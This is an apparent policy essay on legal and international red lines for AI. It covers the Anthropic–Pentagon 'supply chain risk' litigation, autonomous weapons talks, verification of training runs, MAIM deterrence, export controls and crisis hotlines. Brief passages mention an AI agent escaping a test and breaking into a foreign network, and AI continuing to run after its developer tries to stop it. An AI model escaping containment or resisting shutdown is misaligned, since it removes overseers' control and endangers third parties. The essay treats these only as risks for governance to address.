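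The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois exclude lawful activity of the federal government from the definition of a catastrophic risk. A state has little power to regulate the US Army, but the exclusion also narrows what companies have to assess. If a developer sells a model for targeting, its safety framework can leave out the risk that a lawful military operation kills 60 people by mistake.

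Some exemption is reasonable, because armies have secrets and can't wait for a regulator during an attack. These are good reasons to let them keep secrets and act quickly, but not to exempt the state from every prohibition.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

Where no law limits a government's use of AI, the supplier's contract may be the only limit. In July 2025, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

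That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that surveillance law was not written with AI in mind. On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to keep compromised technology out of government systems. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

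Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a risk under two laws. The next day one of his under secretaries, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

Hegseth had told Anthropic that his other suppliers never raised such concerns. Hours after the ban, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal. Amodei wrote to his staff that the deal's reported safety layer was "safety theater". But OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and several technology trade associations backed the company, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

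Anthropic sued in two courts because Congress had assigned challenges under one of the laws to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviewed | The designation under a procurement law from 2010, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | The designation under a supply chain law from 2018 |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
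| What counts as a risk | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Manipulation by anyone that could deny a product's function, whatever the motive |
| Latest position | Measures blocked | Designation in force, with Anthropic's request for a rehearing undecided on 20 November |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The government no longer argued that Anthropic could interfere with a model already running on military systems. The evidence showed that the company could not alter the model, shut it down or see what the department asked it. Anthropic's two limits were written terms that it had no technical means to enforce. Lin stressed that the department remained free to choose another supplier.

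The D.C. Circuit applied the broader definition in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic trains Claude with "noble intentions", but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The department would need new versions of Claude, and Anthropic shapes each one. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered deceptive acts, and Anthropic had been open about its restrictions.

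On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse expects the court to agree, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)).

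The contract gave the government little leverage, because it was worth only about one day of Anthropic's current revenue. The designation was a far greater threat. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. A smaller company might have given in before reaching court.

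### Who should decide what is lawful

The government's best argument is democratic. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Missile manufacturers don't get to approve targets, and a few suppliers could end up making defence policy if each added its own conditions. Michael said in a sworn declaration that Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call the company in real time for an exception to its limits. If so, an officer under attack might have had to wait for the company's permission. The government's lawyer also warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

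The Pentagon can also reasonably fear a hidden refusal in a model. Government lawyers argued that a model is too "enormous and opaque" to inspect like a piece of hardware (NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). The Pentagon tests each version before using it, but tests cannot rule out a rare failure in combat.

This is a strong case against letting suppliers decide how wars are fought, but a weaker defence of the blacklisting. The department could have cancelled the contract, and Amodei had offered to help it change suppliers. The D.C. Circuit's majority answered that other contractors also build Claude into their products, and that checking each use would have been slow. That supports removing Claude from military systems, but Hegseth had tried to stop contractors from doing even unrelated business with Anthropic.

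An "all lawful uses" standard protects people only as well as the law does. American agencies have bought people's location records from data brokers without a warrant, on the theory that buying data is not a search. An analyst could use such records to follow a few people, but an AI model could combine the records of millions and list everyone who attended a protest. For autonomous weapons, the main American limit is a Pentagon directive that calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't ban any type of weapon, and the Pentagon can rewrite it.

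A red line that binds only companies leaves governments, the most powerful users, unrestricted. The democratic argument doesn't justify exempting them, because legislators are elected too and can limit an army or a spy agency without giving any company a veto. Anthropic's contract was a poor substitute for a statute because the company could not see whether its customer kept to the terms, and the customer found another supplier the same day.

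### The talks on autonomous weapons

States have been trying since 2014 to agree on a limit on their own autonomous weapons, roughly defined as weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven nonbinding guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons.

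In 2023 the parties gave a group of government experts until the end of 2026 to formulate "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether that instrument would be a treaty. The group's working draft, which its chair kept revising, would prohibit weapons that nobody could use in line with the laws of war, such as those that can't distinguish soldiers from civilians. It would limit where, for how long and against what targets other weapons could operate, and require human judgement and control suited to the circumstances.

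The 2026 sessions were the last under that mandate. Even complete agreement would have given states only elements to negotiate from. After twelve years of talks, no treaty on autonomous weapons is in force.

The group works by consensus, so any one state can block a text. Support is much broader in the UN General Assembly, which voted 166 to 3 in December 2024 for further consultations on these weapons. Russia was one of the three states that voted against. A majority could write its own treaty, as states did for landmines in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China did not join that treaty.

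The other obstacle is defining which weapons a ban would cover. In 2018 China proposed a definition under which a weapon would count only if, among other things, nobody could stop it once it had started. A ban using that definition would not cover a drone that chose every target itself, as long as someone could switch it off. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposes a clearer limit, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. An inspector could at least check what a system is designed to attack. Agreement has been easier to reach on nuclear weapons, and in 2024 the United States and China agreed that humans should control any decision to use them.

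### Why human control is hard to verify

Many states and campaigners want "meaningful human control" over each attack. A military can meet this standard in name only by having someone press a button whenever the machine proposes a target.

In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers spent about 20 seconds on each person marked by a system called Lavender, mainly to check that the target was male. Israel's military replied that its analysts examine every target independently. An outsider who saw only the approvals could not tell which account was true, because the approvals would look the same in both cases.

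A high approval rate may reflect an accurate targeting system or an inattentive reviewer. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets a day and 50 are wrong. A careful reviewer who catches 40 of the mistakes still approves about 96% of the targets, while a careless one approves them all. If the system were more accurate, the careful reviewer's approval rate would be even higher. People also tend to trust a machine more after it has been right many times, which makes them less likely to notice when it is wrong.

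Staffing records are better evidence. At ten minutes per target, 1,000 targets require 167 hours of work, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts. If the unit has only three reviewers on those shifts, each target gets less than a minute and a half. Inspectors could also plant false targets in an exercise and count how many the reviewers reject. They should check whether reviewers see the original evidence or only the machine's summary, because reviewers can't correct mistakes that are hidden from them.

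Even these checks need access that armies rarely give outsiders. Inspecting the weapon doesn't help much, because a software update can turn a drone that needs human approval to attack into one that doesn't. A legislature can demand the records from its own forces, but a rival state will probably refuse to share its own.

### Writing limits for the state

A drafter should start by separating secrecy from permission. A clause might read:

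> The prohibitions in this Act bind every public body, including the armed forces and intelligence services. A public body may keep evidence of its compliance from the public, but not from the court and the legislative committee that supervise it.

Some agencies need an exemption from the limits, such as a defence laboratory that tests whether a model can help make a biological weapon. The law should exempt that activity, not the whole agency. A named official should approve the exemption in writing, and it should expire after perhaps a year. The law should allow no exemption for a use that nothing could justify, such as tracking citizens for their political beliefs.

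A government agency should need a judge's warrant for any AI search that combines records about identifiable citizens, including records the agency has bought. The warrant should name the people concerned or describe a small group, because a warrant to search everybody would not limit the agency. Judges can also approve requests too readily. Between 1979 and 2012, the secret American court that approves intelligence surveillance rejected 11 of roughly 34,000 applications. The government says that it often changes or withdraws weak applications before the court rules. But the judges usually heard only the government's side, so a security-cleared lawyer should argue against the harder requests.

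The supervising legislative committee should receive the number of searches, people affected, and targets proposed and rejected, along with the staffing records. It also needs its own technical staff, or it will have to accept the agency's explanation of the figures. Ordinary lawsuits can't replace this oversight. In 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the claimants couldn't show that the government was likely to intercept their communications, and secrecy makes that almost impossible to show.

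**Purchasing rules** can take effect quickly. In January 2026 a memorandum from Hegseth required "any lawful use" language in the department's AI contracts, and a statute could just as easily make those contracts require logs, tests and a ban on prohibited uses. But an agency can avoid purchasing rules by building its own system or downloading an open model, so they can only supplement a ban on the use itself.

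Purchasing law should also protect suppliers that obey a red line. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, training a model to refuse a prohibited request might count as manipulating the product to deny its function. The statute should let an agency reject a supplier over its terms, but forbid it to label the company a security risk for openly stating those terms or for complying with the law.

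## Keeping the same limits between rival states without escalation

A legislature can bind its own companies, army and spies, but not those of a rival state. If the rival carries on, the state that held back loses an advantage and still faces the danger. In the table below, each state can either restrain its most dangerous AI projects or race. State A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B restrains | B races |
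|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each state gets 3 points if both show restraint and only 1 if both race. But A gains a point by racing whatever B does (4 instead of 3 if B shows restraint, 1 instead of 0 if B races). B has the same incentive, so both race.

An agreement can change this by penalising a state that breaks it. If the chance of detection is q and the penalty is F, restraint has the higher expected payoff once q × F is greater than 1. The penalty has to be above 2 if the chance of detection is one in two, and above 10, more than twice the largest payoff in the table, if it is one in ten. States that can see each other's projects clearly can therefore rely on much milder penalties.

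False alarms raise the penalty needed to deter violations. Suppose a state that breaks the limit has a chance q of being punished, and a state that keeps it has a chance f. Keeping the limit is then the better choice only if (q − f) × F is greater than 1, where F is the penalty as a multiple of the gain from breaking the limit. If q is 50% and f is 20%, the penalty must be more than 3.3 times the gain, and an innocent state punished that heavily may treat the penalty as an attack.

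The model leaves out future rounds. Suppose the two states play every year, and each would respond to a betrayal by racing forever. Each state then does better by holding back, even without any other penalty, provided that both value a payoff next year at more than a third of the same payoff this year. This result fails if the winner of the race gains a permanent advantage, because there may be no next round.

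The model also leaves out the risk that racing harms the racer. Suppose racing alone carries a chance c of a disaster that leaves each side with a payoff of −20. The expected payoff from racing alone is then 4 × (1 − c) − 20 × c, which is less than 3 once c exceeds about 4%. A leader who believed that would not race first, but might still join a race that the rival had started. Persuading the other government that the danger is real can therefore help deter it from racing first, as a penalty would. Real rivalries also involve more than two states, and companies that may not do what their governments want.

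### What the weapons treaties achieved

States have faced this problem with three kinds of weapon.

| Treaty | What it banned | How members check | How states broke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Nuclear weapons for every member except five existing nuclear powers | Inspectors measure and track nuclear material | Iraq ran a secret programme. North Korea hid plutonium, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006 |
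| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons | No inspectors | The Soviet Union secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Developing, making, stockpiling or using chemical weapons | Inspectors visit declared weapons sites and chemical plants | Syria carried out chemical attacks after joining in 2013 |

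The biological weapons treaty is the closest parallel to AI and has the worst record. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Negotiators later drafted an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose the secrets of companies and defence laboratories. Inspection is difficult because a tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. Inspectors would find it just as hard to tell from a data centre's equipment what it is being used for.

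Nuclear inspectors have an easier job because a bomb needs rare material that they can weigh, seal and film. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and designs its checks to detect the loss of that much. Iraq evaded these checks by working at sites it had not declared. After inspectors discovered the programme in 1991, the agency wrote a stronger agreement that gives them access to more places, though each country chooses whether to accept it.

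The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that a ban can be worth having even if some members cheat. By July 2023, members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. The treaty also lets any member demand a surprise inspection of another, but by 2025 none had done so, perhaps because a mistaken accusation would be embarrassing.

### What outsiders could check in AI

Advanced chips are the nearest thing in AI to plutonium. An Nvidia H100, a common model, can perform about 10^15 operations a second in training, and developers typically get about 40% of that. A training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in the American state laws, would therefore occupy about 29,000 H100s for 100 days. With cooling, they would draw about 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes.

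| Part of AI development | What outsiders could check | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factory output, sales and serial numbers | Smuggled chips, and chips that a country makes for itself |
| Data centres | Construction, power lines and heat, using satellites | What the computers are working on |
| Large training runs | Logs and samples of the model, if the host admits inspectors | Runs split between many sites, or disguised as ordinary business |
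| Better algorithms | Published research | Almost everything a laboratory keeps secret |
| Use of a finished model | Products on public sale | Military and internal use, and stolen copies |

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check training runs. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training. The developer would give inspectors a record of the whole run, and the inspectors would rerun short stretches to see whether the results matched the snapshots. They would also have to track chips from the factory, because checking declared chips would not detect training on hidden ones. Both governments would need to trust the inspection equipment, since a rival could use it to steal the model.

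Developers who train more slowly or efficiently would be harder to catch. Over 1,000 days, the same run needs only 2,900 chips and four megawatts, so it would fit in an ordinary industrial building. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every year, about 3,600 chips could produce an equally capable model in 100 days three years from now. An agreement that relies on counting chips would therefore work only for a limited time, and states would have to keep lowering the threshold.

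A ban on releasing a dangerous model is much easier to check than a ban on building one. If a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, American officials can download them and run the laboratory trial with novices without anyone's permission. If an American company only sells access to its model, Chinese officials can test it only with its safeguards on. An agreement on biological weapons would therefore require American developers to share some evidence that Chinese developers of open models disclose automatically.

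### Where diplomacy stands

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites this as an example of a limit that rivals already accept. This limit was easy to accept because neither government had said it wanted to give that decision to a machine, and they did not agree on a way to check compliance.

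The two countries went a little further at a summit in Washington in September 2026. They set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). But Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

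Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, wants the United States and China to reach a common view of the main risks, including runaway AI agents and attacks by non-state groups (Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*). Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, sets out a more detailed agenda. The two governments would first define a "major risk" and a severe loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens if a government fails to report one.

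After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent announced an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of it: that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first would cover a drone choosing a target, but a general who approved the whole operation a week earlier might satisfy the second. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

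Other governments have made broader promises without the two main rivals. The Paris Call of 9 November commits its signatories to work on common tests for frontier models, publish non-sensitive findings, and share warnings of serious incidents. Developers promise to have ways of shutting down the models they control, even during training. But they support independent testing only "where appropriate", and the text prohibits nothing. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, which helps to run the Global Call, complained that the declaration lacks teeth.

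Published versions of the Paris declaration differ in both text and signatories. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies, while the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, with a note that it remains open to new endorsements. The United States, China, Google and Meta are on neither list. The Dutch text and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) name verification among the areas that urgently need results, but Canada's copy omits the word.

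At the Barbados summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres appealed for a framework within a year, and participants called for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). On 24 November, Xinhua reported, he asked the Security Council for common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify their risks. Guterres can bring governments together, but he can't make the United States or China accept inspectors.

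The G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, is a better forum because the United States and China both belong to it. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported in early November that Britain wanted to take AI norms there. On 30 November, the UK Prime Minister's Office proposed a "Manchester Compact" in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The G20 works by consensus, so Britain may have to choose between a strong text and one that both the United States and China will sign.

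The Global Call's goal of an enforceable agreement by the end of 2026 is out of reach. Trump and Xi are due to meet once more this year, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Even if they signed a treaty there, nobody could build an inspection system in the two weeks left in the year. The Chemical Weapons Convention took four years to come into force after states began signing it.

Schwab and colleagues cite a Chatham House argument that coordination between countries will become feasible only after an AI crisis that crosses borders, and then only through institutions that already exist. They think countries can meanwhile close the gaps in their own laws. Only 22% of the provisions they found in twenty jurisdictions are in binding law. Domestic laws would give negotiators working examples to copy, but they wouldn't solve the problem in the payoff table, because the two countries with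 the most capable developers could still race each other.

### When a limit is also a threat

Courts can rarely punish a state that breaks an international limit, so other states have to. A red line between rivals is therefore also a threat. The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966) why such threats fail. The other side may not know what the threat covers, or may not believe that anyone will carry it out. It may also advance in steps too small to justify a response. Schelling's example of this is a child told not to go in the water, who sits on the bank with bare feet in it, then stands up, then wades a little deeper, until the parent is shouting not to swim out of sight.

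President Barack Obama's warning to Syria had all of these problems. In 2012 he said it would cross a red line if he saw "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized". He didn't say how many were too many or what he would do. A year later, a nerve gas attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Obama asked Congress to approve a military strike, but Congress never voted on it. Russia and the United States instead arranged for Syria to join the chemical treaty and surrender its declared stockpile, which was a real gain. Syrian forces then turned to chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical, and used it in smaller attacks for years before the United States launched any strike in response.

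A state can easily advance its AI in small steps. Suppose a state threatens to retaliate if its rival trains a "much larger" model, and the rival makes each model 20% larger than the last. No single increase seems worth a crisis, but four of them more than double the size. A precise limit helps prevent this, though the rival then also knows exactly how far it can safely go.

Schelling also stressed that a threat works only if it comes with a promise. A state that will be punished whether or not it stops has no reason to stop. A government that threatens sanctions over a training run therefore has to convince the rival that it will lift or withhold them if the run ends.

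### Threatening to disable a rival's AI

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, built a whole strategy on threats of this kind in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It works like this:

1. One state starts a project that could give it lasting dominance over the others, or that it might lose control of.
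2. Its rivals find out, mainly by spying.
3. They threaten to disable the project. They would begin with covert sabotage of the training run, then move to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally to bombing.
4. Each state expects this response, so none of them makes a bid for dominance.

The three men argue that this "already describes the strategic picture" for the leading AI powers, because data centres are large, fragile and easy to attack. To reduce the risk of escalation, they want governments to explain their likely responses in advance, build data centres away from cities, and let outsiders inspect the most worrying projects. They would leave ordinary commercial AI alone.

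This is partly persuasive. A government that believed its rival was weeks from permanent dominance probably would consider sabotage, even if treaties forbade it, and it is better for the rival to know that beforehand. Covert sabotage has also been carried out before without starting a war. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2009 and 2010. But Iran replaced them and within a few years had many more.

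Critics doubt that states could see enough of each other's AI projects. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that computing power and other visible signs are poor guides to how close a project is to superintelligence. A state relying on them could miss a breakthrough in algorithms or attack a harmless project by mistake. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that if AI began to improve itself rapidly, the final stage might be over before a rival could notice and respond, so the red line would have to come well before AI became dangerous.

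Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), doubt that sabotage would be reliable enough to deter a rival. A developer can keep copies of a model in several places and resume training elsewhere, whereas a country can't recover cities destroyed by nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence also threatens retaliation after an attack, while the sabotage proposal requires a state to strike first, against a project that has not yet harmed anyone.

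Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence can work without perfect information or an exact line, and that big AI projects involve too many people and too much equipment to stay secret. They also think the alternatives are worse, since an unrestrained race could end in a loss of control and a treaty would itself need enforcement.

A treaty does need enforcement, as the reply says, but the threat has to be believable. Suppose that, in the payoff table, a rival racing alone leaves a state with 0. A successful attack would return both states to 1, but it might start a war that lowers the attacker's payoff by 20. Even if the attack were certain to work, it would be worthwhile only if the chance of war were below about 5%. Bombing a data centre in the United States or China would surely be riskier than that. Covert sabotage might keep the risk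 below 5%, but it is the method most likely to cause only a delay.

An attack can also make later checks harder. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, Iraq put more money and people into the secret programme that inspectors discovered ten years later. A state that expected attacks on its data centres would have good reason to bury them, scatter them and keep inspectors out. It might also rush to finish its AI work before the attack came. This kind of deterrence is a poor basis for a red line, though states may end up relying on it if they agree on nothing else.

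### Export controls as a milder threat

Export controls put pressure on a rival without damaging anything. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of its most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and it has revised the rules many times since. Export controls have advantages over sabotage because a government can announce them openly, tighten or loosen them by degrees, and reverse them if the other side changes course.

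China has answered American export controls with its own. On 3 December 2024, the day after Washington tightened its chip controls, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics and military equipment. In 2025 it also restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and motors. ABC News describes the rare-earth controls as a response to American tariffs, so they are weaker evidence that chip controls provoke retaliation. But they showed both governments that China could retaliate against a wide range of American industries, and in September 2026 the White House was still trying to get shipments back to normal.

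China has also tried to stop needing American chips. The most advanced one it can buy with a licence is Nvidia's H200. Bessent told CNBC that China had ordered few because it was building its own, AsiaOne reported. He thinks China is "probably many years behind". He has an interest in saying so, but even slow progress would matter for verification. American officials can count the chips Nvidia sells more easily than those made in Chinese factories, so controls that speed up China's chip industry may weaken a future agreement.

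Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened its export controls again, including for overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. China Daily's *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial in a state newspaper, had already complained that Washington was calling for cooperation on AI while restricting exports. The complaint is self-serving, but it points to a problem Schelling would have recognised, which is that the controls may slow China down but give it no reason to keep a limit. Bessent says American laboratories must keep their lead, which suggests that the controls will stay however carefully Chinese developers behave. To use export controls as a penalty, Washington would have to reserve some for a breach and state what would end them.

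### Making a crisis less likely

Rivals who can't agree on a ban can still agree to warn each other. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union promised at least 24 hours' notice before launching long-range ballistic missiles, so that neither would mistake a test for an attack. A similar clause for AI might read:

> Each state shall notify the other at least 60 days before a training run above the agreed size begins, giving the run's location, dates and number of chips. This notice does not give the other state a right to block the run.

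Such notice reveals little that a satellite would not. If a state finds a huge data centre at full power and has received no notice, it can ask the other state about the missing notice. The clause would have to cover military projects, or the most worrying runs would be exempt.

**Hotlines** matter most when AI does something nobody ordered. Suppose an American company's agent escapes from a test, as OpenAI's models did in July, and breaks into a Chinese power company. Chinese officials would see an attack from American computers. American officials could use a hotline to tell them within the hour which company was responsible, how to recognise the agent and when its developer had shut it down. The Chinese officials might not believe this, so the message should include technical details they can check.

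A hotline is useless if nobody answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking". Operators on the line between Washington and Moscow have long sent test messages every hour. The AI channel should have duty officers on both sides, routine tests and joint exercises with invented incidents.

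Both governments also need the same definition of what to report. As with reports to a national regulator, the trigger should be an observable event, such as an AI system entering a computer network abroad without permission or continuing to run after its developer has tried to stop it.

The response to a suspected breach should start small and leave time for an answer. The two states could agree on a sequence such as this:

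1. The state that suspects a breach sends its evidence privately, and the other has seven days to reply.
2. If the reply doesn't settle the matter, technical experts from both sides, or from a country that both trust, examine the logs or visit the site within 30 days.
3. If the other state refuses, or the experts confirm a breach, the first state may suspend named benefits, such as chip sales or access to its cloud computing.
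4. It restores them once the experts confirm that the project has stopped.

Fixed deadlines could be too slow if a model were about to escape control, so the agreement should let either side demand an immediate call between leaders. It should also rule out attacks on data centres. India and Pakistan similarly agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear sites, and since 1992 they have exchanged lists of those sites every January, even in years when their armies fought. The lists don't prove that either country has declared every site, but they tell each government which sites it has promised not to attack.
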